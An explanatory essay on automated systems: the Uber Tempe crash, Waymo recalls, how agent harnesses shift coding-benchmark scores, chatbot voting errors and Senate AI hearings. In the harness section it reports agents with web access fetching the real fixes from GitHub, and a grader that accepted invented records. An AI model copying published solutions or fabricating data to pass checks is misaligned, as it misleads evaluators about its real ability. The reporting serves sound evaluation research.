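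One of these rules used an object's label to decide what goal, if any, to give it. The software predicted that an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk, although the software could predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it had tracked that person as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement.

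### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The Board used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
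|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
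| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software never labeled her a pedestrian, but its changes of label did as much damage as the wrong labels. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions it could not calculate a speed, so it went back to predicting that the object was standing still.

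Her earlier positions were enough to predict her path approximately, without any label for what she was. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which by the Board's measurements of the road began about 20 feet from that kerb. She had therefore covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A straight line through those two points puts her at the edge of the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact and well inside it when the car arrived, which is very nearly what happened.

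Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even trained its operators for this with motorised dummies. But the Board found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the data from all those trips could not change the goal the software gave such pedestrians.

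### The pause and the brakes

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then delayed braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay allowed the system to recheck the hazard and gave the human operator time to act, but the system didn't alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still avoid a crash within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

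Uber told the Board it had introduced the pause because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it, and a test system detects many hazards that aren't there. The threshold on a sepsis alert involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers.

Removing the pause, the most notorious of these rules, would have achieved little on its own. With 1.2 seconds left, the car had about 22 metres to go, and Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up meant it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed. A rough calculation from the Board's figures, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives an impact at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later dropped the pause and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same calculation gives about 23 mph.

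The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements for the investigators. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results are optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also ran the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority,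 and left Volvo's braking on.

### The person in the driver's seat

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

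The Board found that three failings at Uber contributed to the crash: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. In autumn 2017 Uber went from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. The Board also named as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

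According to research that the Board cites, people become more complacent as automation improves, because they are poor at spotting rare failures. A human supervisor therefore becomes a weaker safeguard for an unfinished system as the software's mistakes become less common.

### Would a better recogniser have saved her?

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 could probably have predicted that she would cross its path if its software had labelled her a pedestrian early and kept that label, because it could then have measured her speed. Uber later replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the crash. This was the company's own simulation, and the new software also kept each object's history and allowed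 for jaywalking, so the result doesn't show how much the recogniser contributed.

But the old recogniser would probably have been good enough if the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions when her label changed, because it could then have projected her path as a straight line. Volvo's automatic braking might also have saved her, as might an operator who was watching the road. A better model was only one of several single changes that could have prevented the crash.

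The Board considers recognising objects hard for any driving system, so it says developers should expect mistakes and build in other protection. That seems right to me as engineering, and it doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2018. Better recognition would have made label changes rarer, but each remaining change would still have been dangerous because of the rule that discards an object's tracking history. The pause, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo system would also still have been in place when the next mistake happened.

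### How much of a Waymo is learned

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* rejects the common contrast between the two companies as false, or at least greatly exaggerated. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end system, in which one learned model turns camera images into driving decisions. People often say that Alphabet's Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, by contrast still depends on many hand-written rules.

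Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a large "foundation model" as the basis of the whole system. The post describes one learned part that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and another, trained with Google's Gemini model, that interprets unusual scenes. A third uses their output to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. Learning therefore now covers much later stages of the driving process than it did in 2018.

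| Link | Uber's test car, 2018 | Waymo, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Almost certainly learned | Learned |
| Tracking | Hand-written rule that discarded history when the label changed | At least partly learned |
| Prediction | Hand-written goals for each label, combined with past movement | Learned |
| Planning | Apparently hand-written | Learned model proposes paths; a separate layer checks them |
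| Emergency braking | Hand-written pause and limits | Not public |

In *Waymo AI*, a personal-site write-up of the 2025 post, Ben Gravell presumed that the checking layer was not learned. In August 2026, Waymo (2026) called it a separate, "AI-based" safety system that monitors every path the main system proposes. It may well combine a learned part with written limits drawn from physics and traffic law, but outsiders can't tell in what proportion.

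Waymo says it keeps the layer because a purely end-to-end system is a black box. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in its cars, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't refresh the page. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since Waymo's competitors are betting on end-to-end systems. Still, the Tempe investigation supports him on one point. The software kept separate labels, predictions and plans that investigators could read, so the Board could find the rule that discarded the woman's history.

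### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars kept stopping for buses and then driving on too soon. The company explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety.)

The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes register that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. The feature had not caused this kind of problem before the release. This is close to the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described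 in 2015, in which changing one part of a system disrupts another part that nobody changed.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

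Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it didn't end the problem, but it may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The regulator has not made the total public, and the periods before and after the fix are very unequal. The fault appeared in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 36 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, roughly 80% of them would have come after the fix, even without any growth in the fleet. If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate fell by almost three-quarters. Comparing the number of incidents per school week before and after the fix would show how much it helped.

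At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, does not yet give a probable cause. The car was right to stop, and the design question is why one mistaken "No" was enough to make it drive on.

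### Freeway construction zones

The other recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo gives the history in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and had updated all its driverless cars by the end of the month.

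According to the filing, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise that they were entering a construction zone. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception failure, and perception in Waymo's cars is learned. Prioritising another hazard over the zone is a planning failure, and the planner is partly learned and partly subject to checks that might be learned or hand-written. The filing's wording allows for either failure or both. Waymo's remedy addressed both perception and planning. Outside the car, it improved information about planned closures and the ability of remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

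Neither recall filing specifies whether the fault lay in a learned or a hand-written part, and the "Description of the cause" field is blank in both. In the school-bus case, it is reasonable to infer that a change to a learned part disrupted a hand-written one, because the change was to prediction, which Waymo describes as learned, and it affected an older feature that sounds like a rule. In the construction case, there isn't enough information to tell.

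### The recalls and the crash record

None of this means that Waymo's cars crash often. By March 2026 they had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver, according to a Waymo figure repeated by ByteByteGo. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports the company's statement that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo produced that number, which depends on an estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets. But the difference is large enough that the estimate could be off by a fair amount and Waymo's cars would still have fewer of these crashes.

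A car can have a good average safety record and still repeat a dangerous mistake, though, just as an alarm that never goes off has a low average error when sepsis is rare. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations came in a little over seven weeks, or about one for every 1.2 million miles, and no one was hurt. A fault like that barely affects crash statistics until a child steps out and is hit.

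Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. In the Austin incident, six vehicles went by while children were boarding, and only one was a Waymo. But human drivers make their mistakes separately, while the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so one flaw can affect many of them. In the Bay Area, seven cars made the same mistake on the same day. Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, although the fix was incomplete in all of them.

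A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation separate from its school-bus investigation. The opening notice lists one injury and no deaths.

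## How much the software around a language model matters

A harness is the software between a language model and whatever the model is supposed to change, much like the hand-written rules between the recogniser and the brakes in Uber's test car. A harness's effect is easier to measure than that of a rule in a car, because researchers can give the same model the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores. Several groups did this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

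### One step of the loop

A coding agent works in the same loop as the agent that settles an invoice. The model proposes a step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole history each time, along with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. If a command fails, the harness can pass on the error message or try again. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or length.

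Products make these choices differently. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three harnesses for coding. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. OpenCode sends about 7,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude Code about 16,600, and both add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. When the history grows too long for the model, these two condense it, while mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, this ended 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks, although the other two harnesses failed most of those tasks as well.

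### The case that the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models work on long tasks, the harness, meaning the software around the model, often affects the result more than the choice of model. Its main example is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that gives an agent a real software project and a change to make, then checks the result with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models, all in the standard harness, ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 percentage points, almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

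A larger gap appears on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine harnesses that all ran Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%, with margins of error of 3 points or less where the leaderboard gives them. Claude Code, made by the same company as the model, scored lowest.

Leaderboards are weak evidence about what causes differences in scores, since different teams build the harnesses and can tune them to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier. The bare harness could not trim the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness did both, and the full harness also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved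 state. Each score is the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

| | Bare | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching the harness, the software around a language model, changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. A different model scored highest in each harness.

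The design favours this result, because the researchers chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made the bare harness weak. The changes in which model wins are less convincing than the overall rise from left to right, because a lead of 2.5 points on 100 tasks could easily be luck.

### Running the same thing twice

An agent's results can vary between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Most harness comparisons run each combination only once, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance rather than the harness.

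Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on 447 other tasks. They reran every model at least once and used the reruns as a basis for comparison. They blocked internet access because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub, where the projects are stored.

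None of the three harnesses (the software around a language model) led consistently. On the hard tasks, each scored best with two of the seven models, and two tied for best with the remaining one. On the larger set of tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in 8 of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses with the same model. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, although one sends about twenty times as much introductory text as the other.

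Liu and Han also counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. On the hard set, rerunning the same model and harness changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. If a harness were better at certain tasks, it should do better on the same ones again. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks that only one of a pair of harnesses passed in each round. The same harness passed both times on five of these tasks, and the passing harness switched on seven, about what chance would produce.

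One of their comparisons shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first round. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both rounds combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is how the harnesses handle their limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, but chance could explain the gain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode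 scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

The harness often had a bigger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

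The hard set has only 45 tasks, which would reveal a 13-point gap only about half the time, so it can't rule out much. The larger set is better evidence, but Liu and Han tested only three harnesses, all of them polished coding tools.

### Splitting up the variation

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in harness *H*. Across a grid of models and harnesses,

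Var(*B*) = Var_*M*(E_*H*[*B*]) + Var_*H*(E_*M*[*B*]) + interaction

The first term comes from averaging each model's scores over all the harnesses and measuring how much those averages vary. The second does the same for each harness, averaging over the models. The interaction is the remaining variation, and it is large when the effect of a harness depends on the model.

Here is an example with invented scores:

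| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Model B | 41 | 58 | 49.5 |
| Average | 43.5 | 56.5 | 50 |

The two model averages each lie 0.5 from the overall average of 50, so the model variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The harness averages each lie 6.5 from it, so the harness variance is 6.5² = 42.25. Without interaction, model A in harness 1 would score 50.5 + 43.5 − 50 = 44, but it scores 46. The other three scores also differ by 2 points from the values calculated this way, so the interaction variance is 2² = 4. The three parts add up to 46.5, the variance of the four scores.

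In this example, the harness accounts for 91% of the variation in scores and the model for about half a percent. The interaction between them accounts for only 9%, but that is enough to reverse the ranking, with model A leading by 5 points in harness 1 and model B by 3 in harness 2. A buyer who saw only the harness 1 scores would choose the wrong model for harness 2. With one run for each score, though, nobody could tell this interaction from chance, so a real grid needs repeated runs.

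Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, made a similar calculation and got the opposite result. They first fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whose faults included instructions that left out things the hidden tests checked. They then ran three open models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses on the 642 remaining tasks. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

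These percentages understate how much the model and the harness matter, because they are shares of the variation in individual passes and failures, which depends mostly on the task and on luck. The model's 2.65% corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the average scores of Kimi K3 and Inkling, and the harness's 0.29% to a gap of 3 points between the best harness, OpenCode, and the worst, Pi.

Applying Zhang and colleagues' formula to the average scores in both studies puts them on the same scale, in squared percentage points:

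| Source of variation | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Harness | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The formula measures variation among the models and harnesses chosen for testing. Zhang and colleagues chose similar models and very different harnesses, while Dan and colleagues chose three finished harnesses and included one model that was clearly weaker than the others. Without the bare harness, the harness variance in Zhang and colleagues' study falls from 16.7 to 6.7. That is still far more than the model variance, so the bare harness doesn't explain the whole result.

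In the repaired benchmark, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which leaves little room for a harness to raise their scores. Inkling, which had more room for improvement, scored between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the harness.

### How one fault can hide a good model

The largest effect in any of these comparisons came from how a harness submitted its answers. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, with GLM-5.1 on 350 coding tasks. An adapter is the software that connects a harness to a benchmark. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove in a strict format. A wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. The benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the patches, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks.

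With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own software worked out the patch from the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of patches now failed to apply, and the agent solved 71.2%. (Liu and Han give 19.1% and 73.4% for this comparison.) The model was the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model was bad at programming, when most of its failures came from writing patches in the required format.

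Zheng and colleagues then compared seven properly connected harnesses with three models, running each combination three times. Hermes Agent came first with every model. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with each of the other two models. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, always came last. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running the whole benchmark cost $12 on GenericAgent and $36 on Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent and a variant evolved from it, the gaps shrink to between 4.4 and 10.3 points.

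These results are mostly consistent. A harness can make a good model perform badly by garbling its output, cutting off its replies or stopping after one failed command. Once developers fix such faults, most of the remaining differences between harnesses are a few points, and which harness scores higher often depends on the model.

The 22-point range on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain, because Claude Code is a mature product. Tuning may account for some of it. Zheng and colleagues tested a variant of GenericAgent made by a program that rewrote the harness using its results on the test tasks. This raised its score with Qwen 3.6-flash by 6.6 points, though they warn that the comparison with the other harnesses isn't fair. Teams that enter a public leaderboard can also use their results on the test tasks to tune their harnesses.

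Test conditions can shift scores as much as a harness does. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model with web access copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks with GitHub blocked. Zheng and colleagues found that some test projects still contained their later history, including the fix. Deleting that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points.

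Finished harnesses can also produce very different results outside coding. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 67 office tasks that mix several languages, such as reviewing contracts, and scored them from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses. Each score comes from the best run, usually out of three, so the exact gap is uncertain, but this probably doesn't explain a difference of 0.225.

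A model may do worse in a harness unlike the one it was trained with. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. That could explain why a Claude model did badly in OpenAI's Codex, but models do not always do best in their own developer's harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher in Hermes Agent than in Codex.

On longer tasks, the benefit of running a model in its maker's harness may be more consistent results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code varied less from run to run in their makers' harnesses than in Claude Code, but their best scores and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

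### When the harness does the model's work

A harness can also make a weak model look strong. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, and remove duplicates and summary rows. In the original setup, the harness did all of this. Models from two leading companies both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

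The scoring was also faulty. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report on its work but never compared the records with the true ones, so invented records got the same score as correct ones. The researchers gave the models the decisions that the harness had been making and scored the results against the true records. Eight models then scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to zero for two older open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed. While the harness was still making the decisions, every model tied even under the better scoring.

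This is one small benchmark, but the same thing can happen in a product. If ordinary code does the difficult part, the product may work very well and show almost nothing about the model's intelligence. That is fine for someone who only needs the trade records, but it becomes a problem when a buyer takes the score as evidence that the model can handle a job the code doesn't cover.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

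The software around a chatbot's model can include the company's instructions to the model and notices that send users to an official site. A programmer who connects to the same model through the developer interface does not get some of these additions and has to supply them.

This difference became a public dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for NPR, reports on a test of seven chatbots that the consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the story, the testers put real voters' questions to Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October, 13.9% of the answers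 about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven chatbots got the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving dates that are too early.

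Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This argument about surrounding software is reasonable in principle. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes directing people to accurate voting information as one of the company's safeguards. A test that bypasses such a safeguard doesn't measure what an ordinary user would see.

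The testers replied that they had got comparable results on Claude's web interface. That is the right check because it keeps the model the same and changes the software around it. If the results were comparable, the missing safeguards account for little of Claude's error rate, and the cause is the model or something the two interfaces share. Measuring the error rate separately for each interface, with every question asked several times, would show how comparable the results were.

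Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, up from about 0.5% in a one-week sample published in mid-October. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register. The company says its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. A link to an official site helps voters who follow it, but anyone who relies on the chatbot's answer can still get the wrong deadline.

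## What lawmakers are told, and whether it misdirects them

Public hearings are one of the few places where outsiders can watch legislators learn about the technologies they want to regulate, such as chatbots, driverless cars and sepsis alerts. In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined the testimony for recurring stories about AI.

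### Six Senate hearings

Leach found three such stories, and each of them helped somebody argue for or against a kind of regulation.

The most hopeful claim was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that AI with general human-level abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but did not explain the figure. Leach argues that promises on this scale make present harms, such as automated scams, seem worth accepting. Caveats also tended to get lost. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, and added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses".

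Another story, that nobody can stop AI, served mainly to dismiss a pause or any limit on development. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law officers. But two of the witnesses, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

The last story tied AI to American values and to competition with China, which made light regulation seem patriotic. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, agreed that something had to be done but warned against China's state-driven approach. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. This approach would suit IBM, but it is also a sensible way to regulate a sepsis alert, whose risks depend on the hospital and the threshold. It works less well for a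 general-purpose agent, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and at one point gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen. The study's appendix lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight as technology industry only, three as a mixture of industry and research, and two as formerly of the industry. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the mixed and former witnesses are counted. That is still the largest group, and no witness came from a trade union or a civil-rights organisation. But a person's link to the industry is a poor guide to what they will say about it. William Saunders, for example, had left OpenAI before he testified.

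It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. As an example of shared thinking, Leach quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so the senator can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach doesn't count how often each story came up or trace any of them to a bill. The study is good evidence of what senators heard but much weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

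The paper also relies on the disputed premise that AI models copy and do not learn, however large they get. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. Leach's account of who testified and what they said doesn't depend on the premise, but the verdict that the technology will never live up to its promises does. One of the benefits that impressed Senator Dick Durbin in 2023 was software that could turn a napkin sketch of a website into working code. Coding agents now do much harder things. The senators had also heard the promise of a cancer cure, but nobody has cured cancer with AI. They had little evidence in 2023 for deciding which promise to believe, so Leach is right that they should have asked for more.

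### The research that officials rely on

Academics also advise lawmakers. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report that state legislators of both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second, on average, among seven groups worth listening to on the ethical and social side of AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but the two parties agreed about academics on that subject. Academic writing about AI in government therefore matters, and much of it is vague about which AI systems it covers.

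Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide the systems governments use into five kinds, according to what an official or citizen can do about them.

| Kind | Example | What somebody outside can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded: people wrote all the rules | ACCESS, which handles benefit claims in Florida | The rules themselves |
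| Glass-box: learned, but an expert can read the result | A Pennsylvania county's tool that scores families for risk of child abuse or neglect | The weight given to each input |
| Black-box: learned, and too complex to read | Amazon's abandoned CV screener, which penalised mentions of women's colleges | Its behaviour on test cases |
| General-purpose: pre-trained for many tasks, usually by an outside company | MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners | Its behaviour, with little control over how the company trained it |
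| Agentic: acts over many steps | The planned version of Bürokratt, Estonia's government assistant | Its actions while it is running |

In these terms, the first Epic sepsis model was a glass box and its replacement is closer to a black box.

Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers on AI in government, the most cited from each year between 2019 and 2025. In 55% of the papers, they could not tell which kind of system the researchers had studied. In 31%, the paper motivated its work with one kind of system and studied another, in a way that mattered to the claim. For example, a paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a benefits calculator whose rules anyone can read. In 41%, at least one conclusion went beyond the kind of system the paper had evidence about.

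An official who trusts such a paper may guard against the wrong problem. Much of this literature is based on black-box models that an agency trains on its own records, so it advises agencies to collect large amounts of good data. A city that buys a chatbot needs to test it on the city's rules, but doesn't need any training data of its own. New York didn't test its MyCity chatbot enough, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

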